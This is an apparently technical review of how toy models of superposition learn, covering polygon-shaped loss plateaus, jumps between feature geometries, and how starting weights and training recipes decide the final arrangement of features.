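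Averaging over W is also a problem because a training run uses one particular W. The variance along the first feature's column is at least that feature's variance, which at a = 1.1 and K = 512 is about 90 times the average over all directions. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* that if the variances of the features fall as i^−a, with a above 1, then the variances along the main directions of the hidden layer fall in the same way after a random projection. They studied a linear model that receives its inputs only through such a projection. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the part of its error due to unfinished training falls with the exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a for b below 0.5, apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same exponent as without superposition, so a random bottleneck doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the data.

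Mixing the features isn't enough to make the model learn them together either. Suppose K = N and W is a random rotation. Every hidden dimension now carries a mixture of all the features, but their directions are still at right angles. Without a ReLU, gradient descent on B then produces exactly the same sequence of functions as in the comparison model, so the features are still learned in order of frequency. Yet the weights in B would be spread over the whole matrix. Chen and colleagues show this kind of spread in the student with superposition at t = 1,000, next to a comparison model that has learned only about 400 entries along the diagonal. The picture of B is therefore weak evidence of whether learning is parallel, and the separate loss curves are better evidence.

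The equalisation thus probably depends on how the overlaps interact with the ReLU and the bias. The experiment can't isolate this interaction, because the comparison model lacks both. Adding them would probably change little. The model's inputs and target outputs are never negative, so a ReLU would have almost nothing to remove. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, a bias would reduce the loss on the most frequent feature by at most 13%, and on rare features by much less. Still, a run with these additions would settle the question, as would a trained student with a random W and no ReLU.

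The choice of loss also matters. Chen and colleagues use squared error, but language models use a softmax to turn their outputs into probabilities and train on cross-entropy. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this combination, loss falls as a power law in training time with exponent 1/3 when the correct distribution is concentrated on a few outcomes. The paper also reports exponents close to 1/3 in the Pythia and Olmo language models. With an exponent of 1/3, ten times as much training leaves 46% of the removable loss, compared with 10% for an exponent of 1. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), by Liu and Gore, who both also worked on the superposition study, cites that study's result only as preliminary evidence that other kinds of scaling exist.

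### Letting the directions change

In the main experiments, superposition is present from the start. Every feature has a column of length 1, the student can't drop any feature, and no two columns can rotate to form a digon. The results therefore concern how superposition affects the speed of learning, not how a network develops overlapping directions.

When W is trainable, frequency again affects which features the model stores. Guo and colleagues trained toy models on 10,000 features with mildly unequal frequencies and ten active at a time. In narrow models, frequent features were more likely to have a column of W with appreciable length, and the rarest features had one only in wider models. Even in models wide enough to represent every feature, the frequent ones took up more of the hidden space and had less interference.

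In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed directions with trainable ones in both the encoder and the decoder, at a = 1.1 and b = 0. At K = 128, this raised the number of weights, excluding biases, from about 16,000 to 279,000. The exponents hardly changed, at 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for K = 128, 256 and 512. The loss was only about 0.001 lower than with a fixed W, compared with a total loss of order 0.01. They conclude that random directions are close to optimal for mid-training, but expect the trainable version to reach a lower plateau eventually.

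Like those for the fixed W, the fits cover only training from about t = 1,000 to t = 10,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the mixing in these runs to the random initialisation, so the features overlapped before training began. They compare the losses of the two versions but don't track the angles between the columns, which would show whether the features kept their random directions or became more regularly arranged as the loss fell.

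## Polygon plateaus in models with two hidden dimensions

Once a model uses both of its two hidden dimensions, it can lower its loss further only by rearranging features within the plane. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues recorded such rearrangements in a 2023 paper on a toy model with six equally important features. Each feature's column of W is an arrow in the plane. In the runs they describe, the loss stayed on long plateaus and fell quickly between them, and on each plateau the arrows matched one of a small set of figures based on regular polygons. They also derived an exact formula for the loss, so readers can calculate the height of each plateau by hand.

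### The exact loss

In this data, exactly one feature is active in each input. All six are equally likely, and the active one takes a value x drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. When feature j is active, output i is

ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bᵢ)

As a function of x, this is a straight line cut off at zero, so the average squared error is an ordinary integral. Chen and colleagues solve it for every case and get L = H/(3c), where c is the number of features. The factor 1/c is the chance that a particular feature is active, and 1/3 is the average of x². With six features, L = H/18.

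H is the bracket of the one-feature loss, with equal importances and with the biases put back in. Each output contributes one term for its own feature and one for every other feature. Write s for ‖Wᵢ‖², o for the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ, and b for the bias bᵢ. If b is zero or negative:

- The output's own feature contributes (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² + b³/s² + b³/s as long as s is larger than −b. Otherwise it contributes exactly 1.
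- Another feature contributes (o + b)³/o if o is larger than −b, and nothing otherwise.

If b is positive:

- The output's own feature contributes (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b².
- Another feature contributes o² + 3ob + 3b², unless o is below −b. In that case it contributes −b³/o, which is a small positive number.

With b = 0, these terms reduce to (1 − s)² and ReLU(o)², the feature benefit and interference of the zero-bias formula.

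A negative bias acts as a threshold. Interference with overlap o causes no error until x exceeds −b/o, but the output is also zero for small values of its own feature. If the threshold is higher than anything the feature can produce, the output is zero for every input. The own-feature term is then 1 regardless of the bias and column, so the loss is flat in those directions.

### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

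Chen and colleagues looked for critical points by writing the loss in terms of column lengths, angles and biases. All corners of a regular polygon are alike, so setting the gradient to zero reduces to two equations, one for the shared length and one for the shared bias. They solved these numerically.

| Figure | Column length | Bias | Contribution of its features to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
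| 5-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 |

The square needs no bias because none of its columns overlap positively. In the pentagon, neighbouring columns overlap by 0.423. When a feature has the value x, each neighbour's output is 0.423x − 0.282 before the ReLU, which stays below zero until x reaches 0.67. The feature's own output is 1.370x − 0.282 before the ReLU, so the final output is zero up to x = 0.21, too low up to x = 0.76, and slightly too high after that. The columns are longer than 1 to compensate for the negative bias. Without biases, the best regular pentagon has a total error of about 0.80, so the biases remove more than two thirds of the error.

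Neighbouring features in the hexagon are only 60 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.872, so suppressing the interference between them takes a much larger bias. As a result, the model outputs zero for any feature value below 0.35.

Leaving a feature out adds 1 to H. Adding a fifth corner lowers H by 0.763 compared with leaving that feature out, and adding a sixth lowers it by only 0.370. Chen and colleagues also found a 7-gon and an 8-gon for models with more features, with H values of 1.749 and 2.773. The seventh corner lowers H by 0.119, while the eighth makes the loss slightly higher than leaving the eighth feature out. For polygons with 9 to 203 corners, they found no solution when the number of corners was not a multiple of 4. So there is a limit to how many features a plane can usefully hold as a single regular polygon, even when only one feature is ever active. With six features, the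 hexagon's loss of 0.0482 is the lowest of any critical point they list.

### Left-over features and dead corners

A square leaves two of the six features over. Their columns have length zero, and their cost depends on the bias.

If the bias is negative, the output is always zero and the feature adds 1 to H, or 1/18 = 0.0556 to the loss. If the bias is positive, the output is a constant b. The feature's own term is then 1 − 3b + 3b², and each of the other five features adds 3b², because the output should be zero when one of them is active. The sum is

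1 − 3b + 18b²

This is smallest, at 7/8, when b = 1/12, the average value of the feature over all inputs. This positive bias therefore lowers H by 1/8 and the loss by 1/144 ≈ 0.0069. With c features, the loss falls by 1/(4c²).

A corner of the square can also be dead. Its column may still be long, but its negative bias is larger in magnitude than the column's squared length, so its output never rises above zero. A dead corner adds the full 1/18 to the loss. Chen and colleagues have seen dead corners only in squares.

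They write these variants with superscripts. Each plus stands for a left-over feature with a positive bias, and each minus for a dead corner. Left-over features with a negative bias get no mark. In 4⁺⁺⁻, for example, three corners work and one is dead, and both left-over features have positive biases. A plain 4 has four working corners and two left-over features with negative biases. The loss of any square with six features is

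(2 + number of minuses)/18 − (number of pluses)/144

Together with the larger polygons, this gives 18 families of critical points:

| Figure | No plus | One plus | Two pluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four dead corners | 0.3333 | 0.3264 | 0.3194 |
| Square, three dead corners | 0.2778 | 0.2708 | 0.2639 |
| Square, two dead corners | 0.2222 | 0.2153 | 0.2083 |
| Square, one dead corner | 0.1667 | 0.1597 | 0.1528 |
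| Square, no dead corners | 0.1111 | 0.1042 | 0.0972 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 0.0618 | – |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | – | – |

Chen and colleagues call their classification partial, so other critical points may exist. Many of the listed ones also have irregular versions with the same loss. In the pentagon, for instance, the sixth column can be nonzero if its bias is negative enough. It can then point in any direction and be up to about 0.53 long. A drawing of the columns may then show six arrows even though the model reproduces only five features, so one has to check the biases too.

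### A run from a square to a pentagon

The paper's main example passes through 4⁺⁺⁻, 4⁺ and 5. The heights of the three plateaus follow from the costs above:

- 4⁺⁺⁻ has three features that always output zero or a constant, two of them with positive biases: 3/18 − 2/144 = 0.1528.
- 4⁺ has two such features, one of them with a positive bias: 2/18 − 1/144 = 0.1042.
- The pentagon has one left-over feature with a negative bias, plus the errors on its own five: (1 + 0.237)/18 = 0.0687.

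On the first plateau, the model reproduces three features and outputs a constant 1/12 for two others, which have positive biases. The sixth feature is the dead corner. When the loss drops, one plus and one minus disappear together from the polygon's label. One of the two positive-bias features probably grew a column and became a working corner in place of the dead one. The dead feature could not have recovered on its own, because no gradient reached it through its own output.

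The model's columns now form a complete square, and it reproduces four features without error. In the second drop, the column for the remaining positive-bias feature also grows. The square has no free corner for it, so the columns rearrange into a pentagon. The angle between neighbours shrinks from 90 to 72 degrees, the columns lengthen from 1 to 1.17, and the biases fall from 0 to −0.28. The model now makes small errors on the original four features but also represents a fifth. The feature that was dead on the first plateau is still missing at the end.

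In *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective*, the statistician Di Cook (2025) pictures the data points lying along six axes in six-dimensional space, with W projecting them onto a plane. An axis that points straight at the viewer shrinks to a dot, so its feature is invisible. Cook expects the loss to step down when an extra axis is drawn out from zero. Both drops in this run fit that description, although only the second adds a corner to the figure.

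### The training runs

In their first set of experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 training points and trained with minibatch stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They used batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.005 and 4,500 epochs (passes through the training data), or 225,000 steps. Each run began at a 4-gon plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. They chose this start so that runs would soon reach high-loss critical points, which makes transitions easier to observe.

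The paper shows the main example and seven further runs, which are all the runs with a transition among 30 random seeds. In roughly three quarters of the seeds, no transition occurred within 4,500 epochs.

| Sequence | Runs | Loss | Features reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1 → 2 → 3 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1 → 2 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2 → 3 → 4 |
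| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3 → 4 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 | 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 | 3 → 4 → 5 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 3 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 4 → 5 |

Chen and colleagues also list 5 → 5⁺ among the transitions they encountered, though none of these eight runs is labelled with that transition. At every transition, their estimate of the local learning coefficient rose as the loss fell.

In the second set of experiments, 400 runs started from random samples of the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to parameters that explain the data well and are plausible under the prior. The posterior was based on only 100 data points, so the samples varied a good deal. Over 5,000 epochs of training on 1,000 points, the loss curves were again dominated by plateaus at the loss values of known critical points.

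The 400 runs show that the plateaus don't depend on starting from a noisy square. They are weaker evidence about the exact arrangements, because neighbouring levels in the catalogue can differ by as little as 0.007, and a plateau at the right height may not have the right geometry. The identification is much firmer for the eight individual runs, since the paper also plots their columns and biases.

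### Positive biases decide which features can still grow

In the table's sequences, every drop removes one plus and adds one feature. If there is a dead corner, the drop also removes a minus. All eight runs end on a figure with no pluses, so the number of drops in each run equals the number of pluses it began with, even though the runs end with anywhere from two to five features.

The loss formula suggests why, although Chen and colleagues do not present this as their explanation. A left-over feature with a positive bias has an output above zero, so the ReLU passes gradients through it. The output is too high whenever some other feature is active, and the model can lower it by pointing the left-over column away from that feature's column. Added up over all the other features, the gradient of H with respect to the left-over column is

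3b Σⱼ Wⱼ

In a regular polygon, the other columns sum to zero, so their pushes on the left-over column cancel and it stays where it is. If the other columns don't sum to zero, the left-over column grows in the direction opposite to their sum, where the figure has a gap.

A left-over feature with a clearly negative bias gets no gradient through its own output, however much room there is in the plane. Gradients through other outputs can still move its column to reduce interference, but they can't help the model reproduce the feature.

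Minibatch noise doesn't help revive dead features either. A dead feature's output is zero on every training example, so the gradient through it is also zero on every example and doesn't vary between minibatches. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* mentions a more general observation, that the noise at degenerate critical points is proportional to the curvature of the loss. Dead features are an extreme case, with no curvature and no noise.

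The step from 5 to 5⁺ fits this account less well. The bias of the left-over sixth feature must rise from a negative value to 1/12, but a feature that never fires gets no gradient to raise its bias. Perhaps the run reaches the pentagon while the sixth feature still fires for its largest values. The run would then be just outside the flat region, and training could raise the feature's bias.

### Saddles and flat regions

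For most of the figures, the formula shows whether a plateau is a saddle or a place where a run has stopped for good.

Squares with at least one plus and at least one minus are saddles. Take 4⁺⁻, and suppose the dead corner's column has length 1, so that it balances the working corner opposite. Nothing holds it at that length, because as long as the left-over columns are zero, the loss doesn't depend on it. If it becomes a little shorter, the columns no longer sum to zero, and the positive-bias feature starts to grow into the dead corner's direction. The growing column in turn pushes the dead one to shrink further. To second order, if the dead column shrinks by Δ and the new column has length ε, H changes by

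ε²/4 − εΔ/4

This is negative whenever ε is smaller than Δ, so there is a way down.

With the learning rate of 0.005, this formula implies that a small deviation from the saddle grows by a factor of e only about every 700 epochs. A run that starts very close to such a saddle could spend much of its 4,500 epochs there, which may be one reason so few seeds showed a transition. With a larger initial imbalance, the run would leave the saddle sooner.

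The figures with no plus, such as 4⁻⁻, 4⁻, 4 and 5, are flat regions where a run can stay indefinitely. In the squares, the working corners have no error and the remaining features contribute exactly 1 each to H. A small change in the weights can't reduce the corners' error below zero and doesn't affect the other features' contribution. These points are therefore local minima, and the weights can drift in many directions without changing the loss. The same is true of the pentagon, because its five corners are at their own minimum and the sixth feature contributes a constant. The run that ended at 4⁻ had more than three times the loss of the hexagon, and further training with the same loss function would not have lowered it.

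At 5⁺ the sixth feature gets a gradient, but it pushes the feature's column back to zero. A short column of length ε overlaps with the five long ones and raises H by about 1.7ε². Chen and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss at this point and found it positive in every direction except rotation of the whole figure. This explains why neither version of the pentagon leads to the hexagon by small downhill steps. They never saw a training run make that transition, even though the Bayesian posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of data points grows.

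The hardest case is 4⁺ with all four corners working, which four of the eight runs left for the pentagon. With zero biases, the growth of a fifth column and its repulsion by the square cancel exactly. With the positive bias, repulsion outweighs growth because the ReLU no longer zeroes the negative overlaps. With everything else fixed, a new column of length ε raises H by 1.25ε². So 4⁺ doesn't look like an ordinary saddle, since the first step toward the pentagon slightly increases the loss even though the pentagon's own loss is much lower.

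The training runs may get over this rise because they don't follow the exact loss. In a sample of 1,000 points, some features appear more often or with larger values than others, so the pushes from the four corners don't quite cancel, and the small batches add more noise. The fifth column can then be long enough for the square to begin opening. Training on the exact loss from the same starting weights would test this explanation. If it is right, those runs should stay at 4⁺ much more often.

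### What the starting point leaves out

These runs begin with four columns already long and at right angles, so they skip the early growth from small random weights. They can't show how a model gets to a square, or whether it usually passes through one.

The starting biases also matter. Even without positive biases on the leftover features, a square with four working corners has a loss of only 0.111, so the runs with plateaus at 0.26 and 0.27 must have started with some corners' biases far from zero. Large negative biases produce dead corners. In a model that starts with small columns and zero biases, the bias of each unlearned feature first rises towards the feature's average value, which keeps its output active. Dead features should then be less common than in these experiments, and more runs might reach the pentagon or the hexagon. The early growth law predicts this, but the eight runs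 don't test it.

Starting from posterior samples avoids the hand-made square, but these samples still differ from ordinary starting weights because they come from a distribution that already accounts for 100 data points and is shaped by the same critical points. Both sets of runs also use data with exactly one active feature and only two hidden dimensions, which limit the polygons to a few corners. Within these limits, the number of features reproduced and the signs of the remaining biases explain the plateaus.

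## Jumps between geometries in larger models

In a plane, six features can form only a few figures. In more dimensions, features can form digons, triangles and tetrahedra in separate subspaces, and a feature can move between these groups during training. Elhage and colleagues described two examples of this in their short section on learning dynamics, a model with many identical features, whose dimensionalities jump between fixed values, and a model with six correlated features, whose columns pass through a series of solid figures.

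### Features that jump between fixed dimensionalities

The models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions have identical features. Elhage and colleagues picked a run that ended in digons and plotted the loss and every feature's dimensionality during training. Some features jump from one dimensionality to another, and some swap places. The loss drops suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

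*Toy Models of Superposition* calls these "energy level" jumps, after the electrons in an atom, which can have only certain energies and change abruptly between them. The analogy is loose because the quantity with fixed levels here is a feature's share of the hidden space, whereas the natural counterpart of energy is the loss, which belongs to the whole model.

Ivanov and colleagues explain why the shares take fixed values. They study the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. They prove that when the features' dimensionalities add up to the full m, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F, a subspace in which F multiplies every vector by the same number λ. Features in different eigenspaces are at right angles, so they don't interfere. If k features of length 1 fill an eigenspace of d dimensions, then λ = k/d, and each feature has dimensionality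 1/λ = d/k. This gives λ = 2 for a digon, 3/2 for a triangle and 4/3 for a tetrahedron. The theorem doesn't explain when a feature jumps from one share to another.

### What a jump does to the loss

Since the features are identical, swapping one for another, for example in a digon, can't by itself change the loss. A lasting drop in loss requires another change, such as room for an additional feature.

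The one-feature loss with zero biases shows how this could happen. Suppose six features share three dimensions. The arrangements below have no positive overlap, so stored features add nothing to the bracket of the loss and each missing feature adds 1.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Dimensionality | Loss | Growth rate of a new column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three perpendicular features | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
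| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Triangle and digon | 5 | 2/3 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three digons | 6 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The table's last column gives the early growth rate of a short new column in the widest gap, relative to a column with no interference. This rate equals 1 minus the sum of the squared cosines between the new column and each stored column that it overlaps positively. In a triangle, for example, the new column lies 60 degrees from two others, so the rate is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

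The dimensionality of a feature in such a group could go from 3/4 to 2/3 to 1/2, with the loss falling by one unit each time. The waits between these drops would get longer because each new column grows more slowly than the last. Once every dimension holds a digon, the squared cosines add up to 1 in every direction and new columns stop growing. This fits what Elhage and colleagues also observed, that the average number of dimensions per stored feature stays close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities.

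In a model with 400 identical features and small random starting weights, all the columns grow at once, so the model doesn't climb this ladder from the bottom. In 30 dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/30, and half of the overlaps are positive. If the columns kept their random directions, they would stop growing at a squared norm of about 0.13. The bracket of the loss would then be about 348, compared with 400 for a model that has learned nothing.

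Thirty perfect digons store 60 features and leave out 340, so their loss is 340. Going from the random crowd to the digons would therefore lower the loss by only about 2%, even though the dimensionality of 60 features would rise from 0.075 to 0.5 and that of the rest would fall to zero. Adding the sixtieth feature to a model that already stores 59 lowers the loss by 0.3%. These estimates ignore biases and inputs with several active features, both of which matter at this size. Still, they suggest that a large model's geometry can change a great deal with little effect on its loss.

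### Two correlated sets in three dimensions

For their other example, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three features. The features in a set are always active together, but each takes its own random value. The columns have only three dimensions, so they can be drawn as points in space. The loss curve had distinct regimes, and in each the points underwent a simple geometric transformation.

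The model first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, then moved to a better nonlinear one. Its features ended up arranged as an octahedron, with the three features in each set at right angles to one another and each feature opposite one from the other set. These opposite pairs, or digons, suit the data because features from different sets are rarely active together, whereas features from the same set always are.

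The data distribution determines how good each solution can be. The table gives the squared error, summed over all outputs, when one set is active and the biases are zero.

| Solution | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 1 |
| Each set collapsed into one direction | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Three principal components | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Two triangles with aligned corners (a prism) | 1/720 ≈ 0.0014 |
| Octahedron | 0 |

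In a collapsed set, all three columns coincide, and every output is the average of the three inputs. The outputs don't distinguish the three features, but they do indicate which set is active and how strong it is overall. That information alone removes five sixths of the error.

The theory of linear networks predicts that the model reaches the collapsed solution first. For sparse data, the variance along the sum of a set's features is ten times the variance along any difference between them. If the model needs 1,000 steps to learn the sums, it should need about 10,000 to learn the differences, and the loss should stay near 0.167 for much of the time in between. A linear model has only one dimension left after learning the two sums, so it can learn only one of the four independent differences, two of which are in each set.

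To do better, the model has to use the ReLU. The two collapsed sets can share one axis by pointing in opposite directions, like the features of a digon, which frees two dimensions for the differences. Gradient descent moves them toward this arrangement. When the columns of one set begin to separate, some overlap positively with the other set, and the resulting error pushes the other set's columns away from the first set as a whole.

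Each set can then open into a triangle around the shared axis until its three columns are at right angles to each other. The figure is a prism if the corners of the two triangles line up along the axis, and an antiprism if one triangle is turned by 60 degrees relative to the other. At these column lengths and angles, the antiprism is the octahedron.

At first the loss doesn't depend on the angle between the two triangles. While the triangles are small, the two sets' opposite positions along the axis keep every output of the inactive set below zero. The angle starts to affect the loss only after the error has fallen from 0.167 to about 0.042, so until then the angle depends largely on the random starting weights. A complete prism has an error of only 0.0014. Turning it into an octahedron would move half the features by 60 degrees and remove less than 1% of the error on the collapsed plateau.

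This may be why Elhage and colleagues saw runs take different routes at the step they label C, although the octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor. In some runs the model went straight into the antiprism, and in others it organised the features into antipodal pairs. They presume that the route depends on which figure the model is closest to when step B ends.

The three-dimensional run also goes through roughly the reverse of the series that Elhage and colleagues found in finished models with less and less room. Those models place correlated features at right angles if they can, side by side if they can't, and in a single shared direction if space is tighter still. Elhage and colleagues compare the run to earlier work on hierarchical features, in which the embedding vectors split into branches during training. They think the analysis in that work could probably be extended to their model.

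### When many jumps look like a smooth curve

Based on the digon run, Elhage and colleagues suspect that seemingly smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps by individual features. The jumps are easier to see when the time between them is long compared with the time each one takes.

Suppose each feature's loss falls by the same amount along a logistic curve with growth rate 1, so the middle 80% of each drop takes about 4.4 units of time. If the drops come at regular intervals, the total loss behaves as follows.

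| Time between drops | Steepest slope divided by shallowest |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.004 |

The curve is a staircase when the gap is 20 but looks like a straight line when the gap is 2, although every feature still has its own plateau and drop.

Irregular timing makes the steps easier to see in the loss curve. If the drops come at random moments with an average gap of 2 units of time, the slope still varies by about 58% around its mean. Reducing this to 5% takes about 67 drops per unit of time, so nearly 300 are under way at once. A model that stores 60 features could hardly have a loss curve that smooth if its features jumped separately at random times.

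When features have unequal frequencies, the loss can fall as a power law. Suppose the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i² and the model learns each feature according to the growth law for short columns. The halfway times are then proportional to i², and the features still unlearned at time t leave a loss proportional to 1/√t. If the squared norms start at 0.0001, each rise lasts about half as long as the wait before it. The first few drops in loss are therefore separate, but they overlap from about the fifth feature on.

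*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) solves a related, simple multilinear model in which each skill is a separate basis function and its strength is a product of trainable weights. In the solution, individual skills appear suddenly, yet the total loss declines smoothly as a power law in training time.

But a smooth loss curve isn't evidence of hidden jumps, because the same power law can come from S-shaped drops or from curves without any jump. In the model without superposition that Zixin Jessie Chen and colleagues studied, each feature improves along an exponential curve with no initial plateau. When the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i² and all features have equal strength, the model's total loss also falls as 1/√t.

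Their student with superposition is a clearer counterexample because the losses of its individual features fall together rather than in staggered drops. But the main experiments fix its feature directions, so the result doesn't show how features behave when their columns are free to move.

### Looking below the total loss

Testing the idea requires a separate loss curve for each part of the task. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) recorded such curves for one million unseen tokens (words or parts of words) in context, over five training runs of English language models. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run.

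This supports the general claim that an average can hide abrupt changes, but it is weak evidence for jumps between feature geometries. Predicting one token may depend on many features, and a sudden change could come from a new computation rather than a rearrangement of stored directions. The sudden increases may have a counterpart in the toy model. When one feature replaces another in a digon, the model reconstructs the new feature better and the old one much worse. With identical features, however, the random starting weights determine which feature is kept, so the result should differ between runs. Changes that recur across runs are more likely to reflect the data.

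Elhage and colleagues also point to sudden changes in other networks, including the learning of modular arithmetic and the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Here too, we can't identify the cause from the shape of the loss curve, because an S-shaped drop can occur whenever several weights have to grow together before any of them is useful. Even a single feature in the toy model follows such a curve as its column grows, while the geometric figure stays the same.

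It is also unclear whether the polygons and polyhedra still form in much larger toy models. Guo and colleagues associate these shapes with models that have only a few hidden dimensions and a few active features at a time. They describe the arrangement in their much larger models statistically. Narrow models have one group of features with columns of nearly equal length and another with columns near zero. As the width increases, more features join the first group, and at a critical width the model represents all of them. That width grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features.

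Their theory treats the interference on a feature as random noise from many small overlaps. If r stored features in m dimensions have equal norms and are spread as evenly as possible, the average squared cosine between two of them is (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). For 60 features in 30 dimensions, this is 1/59. Thirty digons have the same average, but each feature overlaps with only one of the other 59. The average therefore doesn't show whether the interference on a feature comes from one other feature or is spread over all of them.

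If large models spread interference out, features are no longer limited to a set of fixed dimensionalities. Each stored feature instead has a dimensionality of about m/r, which changes only slightly when the model stores one more. The added feature could still jump from unstored to stored. Guo and colleagues examined models that had converged after 30,000 training steps, so their results don't show whether features become stored abruptly or gradually.

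There is little direct evidence for jumps in more than two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues plot one run with digons and one route to the octahedron, but they don't count how often either pattern occurs, and they leave a more detailed investigation to future work. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues independently recorded abrupt transitions between polygons, but only in two dimensions. A public code companion released in 2024 was written to replicate every plot in the paper by Elhage and colleagues. It makes the runs easier to repeat, but replicating the plots doesn't measure how common the jumps are.

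No theory predicts when a jump will happen in these models, either. The growth rates for new columns give a waiting time only if one knows the leftover column's length and direction and whether its bias still allows it to grow, all of which depend on earlier training. A direct test of the sum-of-jumps account would record each feature's dimensionality and loss throughout many runs, then calculate how much of the total decrease in loss happens during jumps.

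## How starting weights and optimiser settings decide the final arrangement

Two runs on the same data can end in different arrangements, and the model with two features and one hidden dimension is small enough to show exactly why. Suppose the features are identical and the biases stay at zero. Write W = [u, v]. If u and v have the same sign, the ReLU has no effect and the bracket of the one-feature loss simplifies to

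1 + (1 − u² − v²)²

The total error can't fall below 1, and it equals 1 everywhere on the arc u² + v² = 1, where u and v are the weights of the two features. Gradient flow changes both weights at the same relative rate, so a run moves straight out from the origin and stops where it meets the arc. A run that starts at (0.03, 0.04) ends at (0.6, 0.8). When the first feature is active with value 1, the trained model outputs 0.36 for it and 0.48 for the other. Its total error is the same as if it had dropped one feature and reproduced the other exactly.

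If the starting weights have opposite signs, their overlap is negative and adds nothing to the loss. Each weight grows independently to length 1, and the run ends at a digon with zero loss, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Random starting weights have the same sign half the time, so half of all runs fail.

More training doesn't help, because the gradient on the arc is zero. Noise from small batches doesn't help either. As long as only one feature is active per input, each step changes a weight by an amount proportional to the weight itself, so the weight can shrink towards zero but can't change sign at any ordinary learning rate.

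A second hidden dimension turns the arc into a set of saddles. Suppose the two columns have lengths u and v along the same line, and give them small sideways components a and b. Growth and repulsion then change these components according to

da/dt = v²a − uvb and db/dt = u²b − uva

in units where a short column without interference grows at rate 1. The combination va − ub, which is proportional to the angle between the columns, also grows at rate 1, wherever on the arc the run has stopped. The columns swing apart until they are at right angles. On a line, a feature would have to shrink to nothing and regrow on the other side, but in a plane it can turn while staying long.

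Four long columns in a plane can escape in the same way. If two neighbouring columns are less than 90 degrees apart, some other gap must be wider than 90 degrees, and the columns on either side are pushed into that gap until all four form a square. With a fifth feature, a short fifth column can still get stuck between the corners of the square.

### Repeated fits and training recipes

Experimenters mostly deal with poor end states by training again. For their diagrams of two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. If half the runs had failed, about four of the nine averaged models would still have been failures. But their models had trainable biases, and their training data sometimes had both features active at once, so fewer runs may have got stuck in a poor end state.

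"Toy Models of Superposition" describes two hidden dimensions as "really challenging" for gradient descent, and much harder than three. To get clean pentagons from five features, the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. In one experiment, they varied how often one of the five features was active and plotted the worse solutions alongside the best ones. This gave a separate loss curve for each geometry, and the curves for the pentagon and for a pair of digons crossed where the best arrangement changed.

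Elhage and colleagues selected most heavily among models with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as on the output. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 of these models, each with ten features and five hidden units, and showed only the best. They say that typical solutions were often similar, but the best ones had a clearer structure. Selection on this scale finds the arrangement with the lowest loss even if training rarely reaches it. For example, an arrangement that only one run in 200 reaches has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs.

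Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on a limited number of examples with 10,000 features, each active in one input out of 1,000. Most features would appear rarely or never in a small batch, making its gradient noisy, so they computed every update from the whole training set. They used 50,000 updates of AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. The learning rate rose over the first 2,500 steps (warm-up), then declined to zero. They considered the number of updates, the full batches and the declining learning rate important for their results. In some experiments they also trained from several random seeds and kept the model with the lowest training loss. These choices mattered much less in models with more than three hidden dimensions.

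A toy model with two hidden dimensions, trained on a large dataset, stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The features all had the same statistics, so the starting weights and the particular training examples must have determined which five it stored. When trained on few examples, the model arranged the hidden vectors of those examples in a polygon, and the columns of W looked disordered.

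Adam Jermyn's replication, published alongside the paper, shows how sensitive such results can be. He followed the published recipe and found the same kinds of arrangement, but the changeovers came at different dataset sizes. His models began to store real features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. In between, his test losses reached 5,000, versus about 1.01 in the original. The differences persisted when he repeated the runs, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain them. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed but couldn't identify it. Jermyn found that changing the strength of weight decay didn't affect when real features first appeared, which was when the dataset contained each feature about ten times.

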